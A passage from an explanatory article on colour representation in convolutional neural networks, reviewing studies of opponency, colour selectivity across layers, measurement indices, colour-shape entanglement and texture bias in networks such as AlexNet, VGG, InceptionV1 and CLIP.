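*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) covers five later layers, mixed4a to mixed4e. In mixed4d, colour features were largely represented in the branch with 1 × 1 filters, so colour isn't tied to large filters throughout the network. This is further evidence against a simple explanation by filter size. It also fits poorly with Bozoukov's suggestion that similar features occur in branches of the same filter size from layer to layer, at least if mixed3a is included. Bozoukov gives examples rather than a full catalogue, so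 we can't tell from them how many colour features there are or how their number changes with depth.

### Where double opponency appears

Filter B shows that two pixels are enough for double opponency, but trained networks mostly seem to develop it in larger filters. In recolouring experiments on AlexNet and the two VGG networks, Flachot and Gegenfurtner found a gradual change from single-opponent to double-opponent units.

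In AlexNet, a large proportion of the first-layer units were double-opponent. In the VGG networks, the first layer consisted mostly of single-opponent units, and most colour-sensitive units were double-opponent by the fourth layer. Flachot attributes this difference to receptive field size. AlexNet's first filters are 11 pixels wide and VGG's are 3, but VGG's receptive fields grow from layer to layer and reach a nominal 14 pixels in the fourth. Flachot puts the critical width for double opponency at around 10 pixels in both cases.

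AlexNet's result shows that double opponency doesn't require several layers of processing. The figure of 10 pixels is less certain, because it comes from only two designs of the early layers (VGG-16 and VGG-19 begin with the same layers). Colour in photographs may vary too gradually for a 3-pixel filter to find many useful colour edges. That would fit the coarse colour filters in AlexNet, but these comparisons don't test the explanation.

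In *Color Representation in CNNs*, Rafegas and Vanrell also found opponent colour pairs for colour edges in the early stages of a network. For single-colour regions, they found that the units covered a wider range of hues beyond the first layer.

Studies don't always define opponency the same way. Rafegas and Vanrell (2018) counted a unit as double-opponent if it responded to two colours roughly opposite in hue. Harris, Mihai and Hare object in *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning* (2020) that such a unit may respond to both colours without distinguishing them. An example is the unit from the first section that computes the absolute value of R − G. No colour inhibits it, so it isn't opponent by the physiological definition.

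### A narrow second layer

Harris and colleagues tested whether a network's design affects how many opponent units it learns. They used a small network that loosely imitates the visual system. Two convolutional layers represent the retina and up to four more represent the visual cortex, followed by fully connected layers. Most layers had 32 channels, but the second had 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32. A small number creates a bottleneck, because all information about the image must pass through those few channels. The main experiment trained ten networks for each combination of second-layer channels and number of cortical layers, 300 in total, on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32-pixel photographs in ten categories.

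They showed each unit uniform patches in every hue and compared its responses with its response to a black image. They classified a unit as colour-opponent if some hues raised its response above this baseline and others lowered it below. They tested for spatial opponency in the same way, using grey striped patterns, and called a unit double-opponent if it passed both tests.

As the second-layer bottleneck narrowed, the share of its units that were colour-opponent rose, approaching 100% at a width of one. At that width the layer has only one unit, so the figure is the share of networks in which that unit was colour-opponent. Most of the colour-opponent units were also spatially opponent. In the layer just after a narrow bottleneck, most units were non-opponent, and opponency returned one layer later. Networks with a wide second layer did not show this pattern. AlexNet and VGG have 96 and 64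 filters in their first layers, so they are closer to the wide networks.

A non-opponent unit can still carry colour information. A unit whose response rises by 200 for blue and by 20 for yellow distinguishes the two, although neither colour inhibits it. Harris and colleagues suggest that the layer after the bottleneck preserves the colour code while its own units become tuned to particular hues. They also suggest that a narrow layer needs a more efficient code. If a layer has only one number for each position, a number that rises for green and falls for magenta is more informative about colour than one that rises for both. Green against magenta was the main opponent pair in these networks.

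As Flachot points out, a weakness of the classification is that the striped patterns contained no colour contrast. Filter B from the start of this section is a textbook double-opponent filter, but it would fail both tests because it gives 0 for every uniform colour and every grey pattern. A filter that computes R on the left and −G on the right would pass both tests, since it gives 150 for uniform red, −150 for uniform green, and 150 or −150 for a grey edge, depending on which side is lighter. Yet it gives 200 − 200 = 0 at a red–green edge. The percentages of double-opponent units in this experiment are therefore not comparable with those for AlexNet and VGG. The finding about colour opponency is more reliable because it depends only on the uniform patches.

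Control experiments indicate that colour opponency comes from training on images with consistent colours:

- Networks with ordinary random starting weights had no opponent units.
- When the researchers shuffled the red, green and blue channels of the images at random, most colour opponency disappeared but spatial opponency remained.
- Networks trained to read house numbers, a task in which colour matters little, had fewer colour-opponent units.
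- Networks trained on images in CIELAB, a colour space that already has opponent axes, showed nearly the same pattern as those trained on RGB.

The bottleneck result is weaker for larger photographs. On ImageNet images 128 pixels wide, opponency still increased in the narrowest second layers, but it fell rapidly as the layer widened, and the organisation by layer was only partial. These networks classified only 5% to 20% of the images correctly, so they are a poor guide to what a capable classifier would learn. On another task, with six types of scene, accuracy reached 80% and the second layer had many more opponent units, but the later layers differed from each other only when the bottleneck was one channel wide.

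How an early layer encodes colour can also depend on how many layers follow it. In *Spatial and Colour Opponency in Anatomically Constrained Deep Networks*, an earlier version of the work, Harris, Mihai and Hare found that each layer they added after the bottleneck moved the pattern of opponent units one layer later. In the larger study, opponency was consistently higher in the second-to-last convolutional layer and lower in the last.

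## Does colour fade in deeper convolutional layers?

Studies have found conflicting results for the later layers. *Color Representation in Deep Neural Networks* (Engilberge, Collins and Süsstrunk, 2017) classed about 7.1% of units as colour-sensitive in every layer of VGG-19, but found that colour had a weaker average effect on deeper units. Rafegas and colleagues found that colour-selective units made up about 40% of VGG-M's first layer, 30% of its second and around 20% of the deeper ones. But Flachot and Gegenfurtner found high colour sensitivity in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, VGG-16 and VGG-19.

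Much of the disagreement comes from how each group chose its images, scored the responses and decided which units to count. Differences between the networks can't explain all of it, because studies of VGG-19 appear on both sides and Engilberge and colleagues reached similar conclusions for AlexNet.

### Colour photographs and their grayscale copies

Engilberge and colleagues ran photographs through the network in colour and then in grayscale. They used about 3,000 pictures from PASCAL VOC, in 20 classes, and about 15,000 from ImageNet, in 15 matching classes. For each convolutional unit, they averaged the response over all positions in the feature map, which gave one number per picture. The unit's colour sensitivity is then:

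S = (average response to colour pictures) − (average response to grayscale copies)

A unit counted as colour-sensitive if its score S, ignoring the sign, was more than twice the standard deviation of S in that layer. The standard deviation measures how widely the units' scores are spread.

Because the threshold adapts to each layer, the percentage of units that pass it is a poor measure of how strongly colour affects the layer. For example, if 18 units in a layer of 20 score 0, one scores +10 and one scores −10, the standard deviation is √(200/20), or about 3.2. The threshold is twice that, about 6.3, so two units pass, which is 10%. If the two nonzero scores in a deeper layer of the same size are +1 and −1, the threshold falls to about 0.63 and 10% still pass, although colour has a tenth of the effect.

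If the scores in a layer followed a bell curve centred on zero, about 4.6% of units would always pass by scoring two or more standard deviations from zero. For any set of scores that average zero, at most 25% can be that far away. Engilberge and colleagues found that the scores did centre close to zero, so their method could hardly have produced a figure like the 40% for VGG-M's first layer.

Another explanation Flachot offers for the low percentage is that the test pictures showed classes without a characteristic colour, such as planes and sheep. Pictures of lemons and strawberries might well have raised the scores. But if every score in a layer had doubled, the threshold would have doubled too, and the same units would have passed.

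The average sensitivity of a layer doesn't depend on this threshold, and it fell with depth. However, S is an average over every position and every picture, so it is small for any unit that responds rarely. A feature map in VGG-19's fifth block has 14 × 14 = 196 positions. A unit there might respond only to yellow buses, giving 98 at a single position, and 0 if the bus is grey. Over the whole feature map, the change averages 98/196 = 0.5. If one picture in 100 contains such a bus, S is only 0.005. A first-layer unit whose response changes by 0.5 at every position in every picture has an S of 0.5, which is 100 times higher, even though the deep unit's response to the bus depends entirely on colour.

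Deep units tend to respond strongly to only a few pictures. When Rafegas and colleagues ranked pictures by how strongly they activated each unit in VGG-M, responses fell off more steeply in deeper units. The fall in average sensitivity is therefore good evidence that removing colour changes the deeper layers' overall activity less, but weak evidence that individual deep units are insensitive to colour.

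### Averaging the patches a unit prefers

Rafegas and colleagues began with the patches that each unit responded to most. For each unit, they took up to 100 ImageNet patches, all of which had to produce at least 70% of the unit's highest response. They then averaged the patches into one small picture:

F = (1/N) × (w₁I₁ + w₂I₂ + … + w_N I_N)

Each I is a patch, and its weight w is the unit's response to that patch divided by the unit's highest response to any patch. The patches are 7 pixels wide for the first layer and 139 for the fifth.

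The researchers then found the direction v along which the colours in this averaged picture vary most, and measured its angle from the dark–light axis b:

α = arccos(b·v / (|b||v|)) / 90°

The index α is 0 if the picture varies only from dark to light and 1 if it varies only in colour. An angle of 45° gives 0.5. Areas where the patches agree count more, so a small area of consistent colour can still give a high score.

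Averaging patches can hide or misrepresent a unit's colour preferences. If a unit responds to red berries among green leaves, and the berries are in a different place in each patch, red (200, 50, 50) and green (50, 200, 50) may average to (125, 125, 50), a dull olive that the unit doesn't prefer. If the patches have many different colours, the average is close to grey and the score is low. Rafegas and colleagues intended this, because they wanted to measure a preference for a specific colour. But a unit that responds strongly to several colours can therefore get a low score.

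Flachot argues that this blurring matters most in late layers, where units respond to complex combinations of colours and shapes. A red spot looks much the same in every 7-pixel patch, but a mushroom in a 139-pixel patch can vary in position, size and angle. The averaging may therefore cause part of the fall from 40% to 20%.

Rafegas and Vanrell (2016), in *Color spaces emerging from deep convolutional networks*, also found that colour selectivity decreased from early to deeper layers. Their earlier method worked backwards from the filters, rather than averaging photographs, to estimate what each unit responds to. The result is useful support, but the method has its own weakness in deep layers, because pooling and other steps discard information and can't be reversed exactly. Rafegas and colleagues later noted that the reconstructions become unintelligible as such steps accumulate.

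In 2018, Rafegas and Vanrell introduced another index, which compares a unit's responses to its preferred patches in colour and in grayscale. Sanchez-Cesteros, Rincon and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Skip Connection for Enhanced Color Selectivity in CNN Architectures*, give its formula, which amounts to:

R = 1 − (total response to the patches in grayscale) / (total response to the patches in colour)

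If a unit's responses add up to 80 in colour and 20 in grayscale, R is 0.75. Unlike S, R doesn't depend on how often a unit responds or on the overall size of its responses.

The choice of index seems to affect the count considerably. According to Flachot, the 2018 study found that an average of 32% of VGG-M's units were colour-sensitive. The earlier percentages of 40, 30 and 20 amount to about 22% of all its convolutional units, since the network has 96 units in its first convolutional layer, 256 in its second and 512 in each of the other three. Both figures are for the same network, so the ten-point difference must come from the index, the threshold or the way of averaging over the layers.

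### Three invented units

The scores can disagree about the same unit, as in this small example. The test pictures show an orange object, a blue object and a grey one. The orange and blue are the colours of the two pixels from the first section, which become the same grey in a grayscale copy. The last three columns give the signed difference S, the ratio index R for the preferred patches, and the colour of the averaged patch.

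| Invented unit | Orange | Blue | Grey | S | R | Averaged patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers orange to blue | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0.5 | Orange |
| Responds to any colour | 9 | 9 | 0 | 6 | 1 | Almost grey |
| Responds to the absence of colour | 0 | 0 | 9 | −6 | 0 | Grey |

The unit that prefers orange has an average response of (10 + 0 + 5)/3 = 5 to the colour pictures and 5 to the grayscale copies, so S is 0. Orange raises its response and blue lowers it by the same amount, so the two effects cancel. The same would happen with red and green, or any other pair of colours with opposite effects. Engilberge and colleagues ignored the sign of S only after averaging, when the effects had already cancelled. Averaging the size of each picture's change instead would give (5 + 5 + 0)/3, or about 3.3.

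The ratio index R detects a unit whose preferred patches are all orange, because R uses only those patches. But R misses a unit that responds to the absence of colour, like the black-and-white detectors in InceptionV1, because its preferred patches are already grey and converting them to grayscale changes nothing.

The averaged patch misses the same unit and the one that responds to any colour, since the orange and blue pixels average to (125, 125, 118), which is nearly grey. Real networks contain a mixture of such units. If the mixture changes with depth, two valid measurements of the same layers can show different trends.

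### Plain colours and deep units

Simple stimuli avoid the problem of choosing photographs, but deep units respond to them weakly or not at all. Engilberge and colleagues tested which hues their colour-sensitive units preferred by using 100 images, each filled with one flat, fully saturated colour, with the hues evenly spaced around the hue circle. They counted the peaks in each unit's response as the hue changed.

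Most units had one or two peaks in their response across hues, even in deep layers. One unit in the fifth block responded mainly to yellow, and one in the first fully connected layer responded to both red and green. But a unit in the fourth block responded to almost every hue except one.

Other units had passed the colour-sensitivity test on photographs but did not respond to any of the flat images. Engilberge and colleagues suggest that these units need shapes or textures. Some may need only a colour edge. The double-opponent filter B from the previous section, for example, gives 0 for all 100 flat images.

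The flat images also varied in lightness. Pure yellow is much lighter than pure blue, so a peak at yellow could partly reflect a stronger response to light images. Photographs provide better evidence about the yellow unit in the fifth block, because the ones that activated it most all showed yellow buses.

In *Processing of chromatic information in a deep convolutional neural network*, their first study of AlexNet, Flachot and Gegenfurtner used coloured discs on a grey background, so the stimuli had edges. The abstract reports that units in higher layers were on average less responsive to colour than units in earlier ones. Flachot's later summary seems to contradict this, describing a "remarkable increase" in the last convolutional layer's response to coloured stimuli relative to grayscale ones.

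The abstract and the summary can both be correct if the abstract refers to the size of the response and the summary to the ratio between responses to colour and grey. For example, an early unit might give 100 for a coloured disc and 50 for a grey one, while a late unit gives 4 and 1. The difference falls from 50 to 3, but the ratio doubles from 2 to 4. Flachot does report that late units responded much less to the discs overall. But a ratio between two small responses is unreliable, and a disc may be a misleading test for a unit that responds to dogs or mushrooms.

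### Recolouring a unit's own patch

Flachot and Gegenfurtner's 2021 study solved this problem by giving every unit a stimulus with a shape it already responded to. The method has four steps:

1. The researchers searched the 1.2 million ImageNet training images for the patch that excited the unit most.
2. They divided the patch into segments of similar colour with k-means clustering. This procedure starts with a few trial colours, assigns each pixel to the nearest one, replaces each trial colour with the average of its pixels, and repeats until the groups settle.
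3. They changed the hue and chroma of one segment at a time, leaving the patch's pattern of light and dark intact.
4. They recorded the unit's response to each version, and also gave the recoloured images to the network to classify.

Suppose a unit's preferred patch shows a strawberry on a leaf, with the berry and the leaf as separate segments. If the response falls when the berry turns blue but not when the leaf does, the unit is selective for the berry's colour. The shape and shading stay the same, so they can't explain the fall.

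With this method, colour responsivity peaked in the last convolutional layer of all three networks. This is the 5th convolutional layer in AlexNet, the 13th in VGG-16 and the 16th in VGG-19, so the peak came at a different depth in each. It may have more to do with the layer's position just before the fully connected layers.

Deep units also responded to more complicated colour patterns than early ones. Some were selective for up to three hues, each in a different segment of the patch. Such a unit might respond best to an orange beak, a blue body and green surroundings. If these parts varied in position between patches, averaging the patches could mix the hues into one muddy colour.

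A segment with the wrong hue usually produced a weaker response than the same segment in grey. This is another reason comparing colour with grayscale can underestimate selectivity. If the strawberry unit responds at 100 to a red berry, 60 to a grey one and 40 to a blue one, removing the colour lowers the response by 40, but changing the hue lowers it by 60.

These preferences seem to matter for the network's answers, since recolouring caused more mistakes on images that excited colour-sensitive units. But recolouring an image affects every layer, not just those units. These images may also tend to show objects with a characteristic colour, which would be harder to recognise in the wrong colour whichever units the network uses.

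The method also has limitations. It relies on a single patch per unit, but the image with the highest response doesn't always represent what the unit generally responds to, which is why Rafegas and colleagues had averaged many patches. Segments based on colour can also combine separate things, so a red berry and a nearby red cup may change colour together.

Recoloured photographs can also differ from anything in the training images. A blue strawberry may weaken a deep unit's response because it is unfamiliar, rather than because the unit is selective for red. This could affect deep units more than early ones, since early units respond to small patches, and small blue patches are common in photographs. It may have contributed to the peak in the last layer, although the discs, which don't have this problem, also produced a relative increase there in AlexNet.

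### From many hues to blue and orange

Flachot and Gegenfurtner found that preferred hues also changed with depth. Units in the early layers of each network preferred a wide range of hues. In later layers, the preferences gradually concentrated along an axis from blue to orange.

Flachot notes that this is almost the reverse of the pattern in macaques. Colour-responsive cells in the thalamus prefer hues along two axes. Those in the first visual area of the cortex have more varied preferences, and those in the second have no preferred axis.

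According to Sanchez-Cesteros and colleagues, natural scenes have a high concentration of orange pixels, mainly from animals, plants and other organic objects, and a smaller concentration of blue pixels, mainly from sky and water. This mixture of colours in the training photographs may partly explain why the range of preferred hues narrows in later layers. It can't fully explain why the narrowing happens only there, because the early layers learn from the same photographs and still have a wide range of preferred hues.

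Late units may instead respond most strongly to the colours that help in recognising objects. Sanchez-Cesteros and colleagues trained VGG-16, DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50 on four small datasets and compared the hues of each dataset's pixels with the hues that units in the last convolutional block responded to most strongly. The correlation was above 0.60 for two subsets of ImageNet and a collection of birds, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

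For a flower dataset, it was only 0.17 to 0.32. Yellow-green was the most common hue in the images, but more units preferred orange-yellow. The researchers explain that yellow-green was more common in the background and orange-yellow in the flowers. This fits the idea that late units favour the colours of the objects to be classified, but one dataset is not enough to establish it.

The same study found that the amount of colour selectivity in the last block depended on the dataset and was similar across the three network designs. A result for a network trained on ImageNet may therefore not apply to the same design trained on birds or flowers. But these networks were fairly weak, and on one ImageNet subset they classified only 20% to 29% of images correctly. The researchers also took each unit's top 100 patches from at most 3,000 pictures, so many of those patches may have been far from ideal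 for the unit. Their selectivity scores are not directly comparable with scores based on all of ImageNet.

### Colour units in CLIP

Representing colour can help CLIP match images to captions, because a caption may mention a red car, whereas an ImageNet label names only the type of car. Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell (2025), in *Color in Visual-Language Models*, examined a version of CLIP with a convolutional image encoder similar to a ResNet. They found the 100 ImageNet patches that most activated each unit and compared the unit's responses to them in colour and in grayscale.

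CLIP had a slightly lower proportion of colour-selective units than networks trained to recognise objects. Arias and colleagues suggest that learning to read text in images may have turned some colour-selective units into pattern-selective ones. We can't tell from this comparison whether this happened, because CLIP also differs from those networks in its design and training images.

The hue preferences of CLIP's colour-selective units had a correlation of 0.965 with the distribution of hues in ImageNet. Arias and colleagues take this as a sign that CLIP was first trained on ImageNet and largely kept its hue preferences when it was then trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. But OpenAI trained CLIP from scratch, so it had no earlier preferences to keep.

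The method may also have produced part of the correlation, because Arias and colleagues used ImageNet patches to determine each unit's preferred hue. If 60% of the coloured patches in a collection are orange, a set chosen without regard to hue will also be about 60% orange. Flachot makes a similar objection to the averaged patches of the VGG-M study. Recolouring is less vulnerable to this bias, because it tests hues that the original photographs rarely contain. The CLIP result also combines units from the whole encoder, so it doesn't show whether their preferred hues narrow with depth.

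Arias and colleagues also looked for units that respond to the names of colours. They made 495,000 images of colour words, such as "red", written in a colour other than the one named, most of them on a background of a third colour. In the early layers, many units responded to the colour of the font or background. Units that responded to a particular colour word, whatever its font colour, became more common with depth. A smaller group responded to both a colour and its name, and the researchers were surprised to find some of these in early layers.

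This suggests that colour information in CLIP partly changes from the colour of a surface to the meaning of a word. But the change may be less complete than it looks, because the images contained only text. The researchers classified a unit as "not activated" if its highest response to these images was less than half of its highest response to ImageNet. A deep unit that responds to red cars would probably respond weakly to images of text, so it could be classified as "not activated" even though it responds to the colour of a surface.

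### Which differences are real?

The opposite trends in VGG-19 are probably both real. Over a large set of ordinary photographs, removing colour has less effect on the average unit in deeper layers. But when a picture contains what a deep unit responds to, its colour can matter a great deal. The yellow-bus unit illustrates both. Engilberge and colleagues gave each unit a class score from 0 (equal activity across all classes) to 1 (activity in a single class). This unit scored 0.22, compared with about 0.12 for most of their other examples. It was therefore somewhat active for many kinds of object, but the pictures that activated it most all showed yellow buses.

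Average class scores rose with depth in VGG-19, and Rafegas and colleagues found units in VGG-M that responded to particular coloured objects, such as red mushrooms. So a deep unit that responds to colour is less likely to be a general detector of red or blue. Rafegas and Vanrell describe colour and shape as strongly entangled in these layers, so it is hard to tell how much of a unit's response is due to colour alone.

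The constant 7.1% results mostly from the threshold. The threshold also accounts for much of the gap between that figure and the 20% to 40% in VGG-M, because a threshold of two standard deviations makes high percentages almost impossible. The percentages from these two studies therefore don't show which network has more colour units.

The decline in VGG-M is harder to judge. Two indexes with different weaknesses both show colour selectivity falling with depth, so some decline is likely, but both indexes become less reliable in the layers where they show it. The share of colour-selective units falls from about 40% in the first layer to 20% in the last convolutional layer, but their number rises from about 38 to 102 because the first layer has 96 units and the last has 512.

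The peak in the last convolutional layer was found in three networks and, in AlexNet, with two types of stimulus. The narrowing towards blue and orange was found in the same three networks, but the evidence comes only from the recoloured patches. Both findings come from one research group, and AlexNet and the VGG networks are similar designs without residual connections, so the results may not hold for newer convolutional networks.

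## Can colour be separated from shape and texture?

A deep unit that responds to yellow buses but not to grey ones combines colour and shape in a single output. The layer as a whole could still represent the two separately, because other units might provide the information needed to distinguish them. Experimenters have a similar problem with photographs, since most ways of removing colour also change an object's shape or texture.

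### Fifty objects in twelve colours

*Joint representation of color and form in convolutional neural networks* (Taylor and Xu, 2021) tested whether a layer arranges colours the same way on every object. The study covered AlexNet, VGG-19, GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, a shallow network with recurrent connections, modelled on the primate visual pathway. Taylor and Xu sampled six to nine layers in each network, from the first to the last.

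The stimuli were 50 objects, including a top hat and a necklace, in 12 evenly spaced hues. All the pictures had the same mean luminance and saturation, so average lightness was not a cue to hue. A second set replaced each object with a uniformly coloured silhouette, which kept the outline but had no internal texture.

The analysis applies representational similarity analysis twice:

1. For one object in one layer, Taylor and Xu correlated the layer's outputs for every pair of colours. Twelve colours form 66 pairs, and the 66 correlations describe which colours the layer treats as alike on that object. They call this the object's colour space.
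2. They correlated the 66 numbers for one object with the 66 for another, and averaged the results over all 1,225 pairs of objects. An average near 1 means that the layer arranges the colours alike on every object.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a layer's outputs for a red mug and an orange mug correlate at 0.9, those for red and blue mugs at 0.2, and those for orange and blue mugs at 0.3. If the corresponding figures for a hat are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.2, each is 0.1 lower than the mug's, so the correlation between the two lists is 1. If the hat's figures are instead 0.3, 0.8 and 0.4, red is closest to orange on the mug but closest to blue on the hat, and the correlation between the lists is about −0.75.

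In the first layer, the average was above 0.98 in all five networks, and above 0.99 in all except AlexNet. It stayed high in the early layers and fell significantly from the middle layers onwards, in every network and for both sets of stimuli. Early layers therefore encode colour almost independently of form, while late layers encode it differently for different objects. In every network except GoogLeNet, the fall was steeper for textured objects than for silhouettes, so internal detail adds to the effect but isn't necessary for it.

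A simple threshold is enough to make a colour code depend on shape. Suppose a unit adds a colour signal c, which is 100 for red and 0 for green, to a shape signal s, which is 100 for round objects and 0 for long ones:

output = max(0, c + s − 100)

Before the threshold, changing red to green lowers the sum by 100, whether the object is round or long. After the threshold, a red round object gives 100 and the other three combinations give 0, so the unit's output depends on colour only when the object is round. Every layer of a convolutional network has nonlinear steps like this, so such effects could build up with depth.

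A single unit can also mix colour and form even when its layer as a whole does not. Taylor and Xu make this point about an earlier finding that individual colour units respond to orientation even in the first layer. For example, one unit may respond only to vertical red–green edges. If another responds only to vertical blue–yellow edges, and others cover the remaining orientations, the layer as a whole can represent the same similarities between colours on vertical bars as on horizontal ones.

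### Is the change real, and what causes it?

Taylor and Xu found evidence against the idea that colour spaces diverge because colour gets weaker with depth. If all 12 versions of a hat produced nearly the same output, small disturbances could scramble their arrangement. To test this, they measured the average distance between the colours of each object, adjusted for layer size. This distance rose through most of AlexNet, fell in VGG-19 and showed no clear trend in the other three networks, yet the colour spaces diverged in all five. Networks with random weights also had weaker colour differences than trained ones but more consistent colour spaces. If weak colour differences caused the divergence, their colour spaces should have been less consistent.

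The choice of objects could also have exaggerated the result. Taylor and Xu picked their 50 objects from a set of 540 because AlexNet's second-to-last layer responded to them very differently, and the colour spaces diverged in late layers. This is a minor concern, because a control experiment using plain bars of the same size at 12 orientations produced the same downward trend. The trend also appeared when the researchers equalised the objects' lightness and saturation with a simple formula based on RGB values instead of one based on human vision.

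Most of the effect comes from training. When Taylor and Xu tested 100 randomly initialised copies each of AlexNet and ResNet-50, the average correlation between colour spaces fell only slightly with depth.

Learning to recognise objects seems to be enough to make the colour spaces diverge, even when colour is not a reliable cue to the object. In Stylized-ImageNet, each photograph takes on the colours and brushwork of a randomly chosen painting, so a banana is no more likely to be yellow than blue. The colour spaces of a ResNet-50 trained on this dataset diverged slightly more than those of the ordinary ResNet-50 for textured objects, and about equally for silhouettes. This counts against the explanation that the divergence arises because training photographs pair colours with objects, such as yellow with bananas.

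The human brain may differ in this respect. In *Representation of color, form, and their conjunction*, Taylor and Xu (2022) used brain scans to study how the brain codes colour together with orientation and with curvature. They found that visual areas V1 to V4 code colour and form independently, meaning that their effects add up. However, their network paper cites signs of nonlinear coding of colour and orientation in the same areas, so the brain and the networks probably differ only in degree.

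### Curve detectors that ignore colour

Some units separate shape from colour. InceptionV1 has curve detectors in four consecutive layers, and those in mixed3b are the best studied. Each detector responds to curves at a particular orientation, and together they cover every orientation. Researchers drew artificial curves to vary one property at a time, and found that the responses depended strongly on orientation but very little on colour or brightness. The best drawings activated a detector by up to 24 standard deviations more than the average image did.

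Like InceptionV1's line detector, these units still use colour contrast to detect a shape. In images generated to activate these units as strongly as possible, the two sides of the curve had bright, opposite hues.

If a pure red berry (255, 0, 0) lies on a green leaf (0, 130, 0), R − G is 255 on the berry and −130 on the leaf, a difference of 385 across the outline. If the berry and leaf swap colours, the difference is −385. Two opposite edge filters, each of which replaces negative values with zero, give 385 and 0 in the first case and 0 and 385 in the second. A later unit that adds the two outputs gets 385 in both cases, so its output shows the outline but not which side is red.

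Taylor and Xu also tested InceptionV1, under the name GoogLeNet, and found that its colour spaces diverged. The two findings are compatible. A unit that ignores colour gives almost the same output for all 12 versions of a hat, so the differences between the network's responses to them come almost entirely from other units, whose response to colour can depend on the object.

A network may also process colour and shape in separate groups of units. *An analysis of information segregation in parallel streams* kept AlexNet's two streams separate through all five convolutional layers. One stream developed colour-selective filters that responded most strongly to coarse patterns. The other developed orientation-selective filters that responded most strongly to finer patterns and were insensitive to colour. The colour stream contributed to classifying animate things, while the orientation stream contributed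 to classifying both animate and inanimate things. However, the streams are divided by type of filter, and a coarse colour filter can still carry some information about shape.

*Contributions of Shape, Texture, and Color in Visual Recognition* (2022) used separate encoders for shape, texture and colour. The researchers assembled three subsets of ImageNet, each containing classes in which one of these cues stood out. The colour subset had 17 classes. Each encoder separated the classes well in its own subset and less well in the other two. Fairly specialised encoders are therefore possible, at least for hand-picked classes, but ordinary classifiers are not designed with this division.

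### Removing colour can remove shape

The berry and leaf are very different colours, but the standard grayscale formula gives them almost the same value:

Berry: Y = 0.299 × 255 = 76.2

Leaf: Y = 0.587 × 130 = 76.3

In greyscale, the red berry and the green around it both round to 76, so the berry's outline vanishes. Even a curve detector that never distinguished red from green would find nothing there. If a classifier then fails to recognise the berry, the failure will count as dependence on colour, although the classifier also lost shape information. Real berries have shadows and highlights, so their outlines usually weaken rather than disappear.

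How much of the outline remains depends on how the image is converted to grayscale. De and Pedersen's method, which keeps each pixel's largest channel, would give 255 for the berry and 130 for the leaf. Averaging the three channels would give 85 and 43. Two grayscale experiments can therefore remove different amounts of shape information from the same photographs.

Other common manipulations have side effects too:

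| Manipulation | Intended target | What else it disturbs |
|---|---|---|
| Grayscale conversion | Colour | Outlines and textures made by colours of similar lightness |
| Hue rotation in HSV | Hue | Lightness, and so the strength of edges |
| Shuffling the RGB channels | Colour | Lightness, because the eye and the grayscale formula weight the channels differently |
| Shuffling patches | Shape | The layout of colours and any large texture; it also adds straight edges |
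| Blurring | Texture | Fine outlines and small areas of colour |
| Filling in a silhouette | Texture | Internal shapes, such as eyes and handles, and variation in colour |
| Style transfer | Texture | Colour and small-scale shape |

Rotating an image's hues can create an outline, just as converting it to grayscale can delete one. A 120° rotation in HSV turns the berry pure green (0, 255, 0) and the leaf dark blue (0, 0, 130). Their grey values become 149.7 and 14.8, so a boundary that was invisible in lightness is now one of the strongest in the picture. Taylor and Xu avoided this by changing hue while holding mean luminance constant.

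Patch shuffling cuts an image into a grid and rearranges the squares. It keeps every pixel, so the overall amount of each colour stays the same, but a blue sky may end up below the grass. It also creates artificial edges where the squares meet. Burgert and colleagues tested the effect of these edges by drawing the borders from a shuffled image over the intact original. With an 8 × 8 grid, the borders alone lowered the score of a ResNet-50 with basic training to 0.54, and shuffling the patches as well lowered it to 0.07. The rearrangement matters most, but the artificial edges do a lot of damage by themselves.

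Blurring averages neighbouring pixels, so it can remove the original colours along with the texture. For example, narrow stripes in the berry's red and the leaf's green would merge into a brown of about (128, 65, 0). A bilateral filter reduces this problem by averaging mainly pixels with similar values, which keeps strong edges sharp.

Burgert and colleagues measured how well such filters work on 800 ImageNet pictures. They scored texture and shape separately, with an unaltered picture scoring 1 on each. The bilateral filter left a texture score of 0.52 and a shape score of 0.80. Gaussian blur removed more texture, leaving 0.35, but also reduced shape to 0.66. Both scores are defined on grayscale images, so they don't measure what the filters do to colour. In the berry picture, the outline would count as missing even before filtering, because it doesn't show in grayscale.

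### The case for texture bias

The best-known evidence on how networks weigh shape against texture comes from images made with style transfer. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) tested cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. In their example, an ordinary ResNet-50 gave a picture of elephant skin a score of 81.4% for "Indian elephant". When style transfer applied that skin to a picture of a cat, "Indian elephant" still scored highest, at 63.9%. People shown cue-conflict images mostly chose the shape.

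The full set has 1,280 images in 16 broad categories, made from 160 pictures that supply the shape and 48 that supply the texture. The usual summary is the shape bias:

Shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Geirhos and colleagues also showed that the network's architecture doesn't determine this preference. A network with the same ResNet-50 architecture learned to rely on shape when it trained on Stylized-ImageNet, where texture no longer predicts the category.

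A network that classifies mainly by texture may still represent shape. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) trained linear probes on cue-conflict images. In AlexNet's convolutional layers, the probes identified shape more accurately than texture (77.9% against 65.6%). In ResNet-50, just before the final pooling step, they identified texture more accurately than shape (80.9% against 66.2%). Shape became harder to decode in AlexNet's fully connected layers, so part of the texture bias may arise near the end of the network.

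The balance between shape and texture also changes during training. *Shape or Texture* (2021) estimated how many dimensions of a ResNet-50's late layers encoded each cue at 18 points during training. The layers were very sensitive to texture at the start, then gained shape dimensions and lost texture dimensions.

The main difficulty for studying colour is that the transferred "texture" includes colour. Style transfer adjusts an image until certain statistics of a network's feature maps match those of the texture picture. To compute these statistics, the algorithm multiplies the outputs of each pair of features at every position and adds up the products. A feature for red and a feature for spots give a large sum if the spots are red, wherever they are in the image. Colour and pattern therefore transfer together. When a network classifies the cat as an elephant, it may be responding to the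 wrinkles, the grey, or both.

### The reply

Burgert and colleagues argue that the experiment doesn't show what networks rely on in ordinary photographs. The transferred textures contain colour and pieces of outline as well as pattern. They also fill the background, so the texture category covers a larger area than the shape category. The human participants answered by clicking on icons of object outlines, which may have biased them towards shape.

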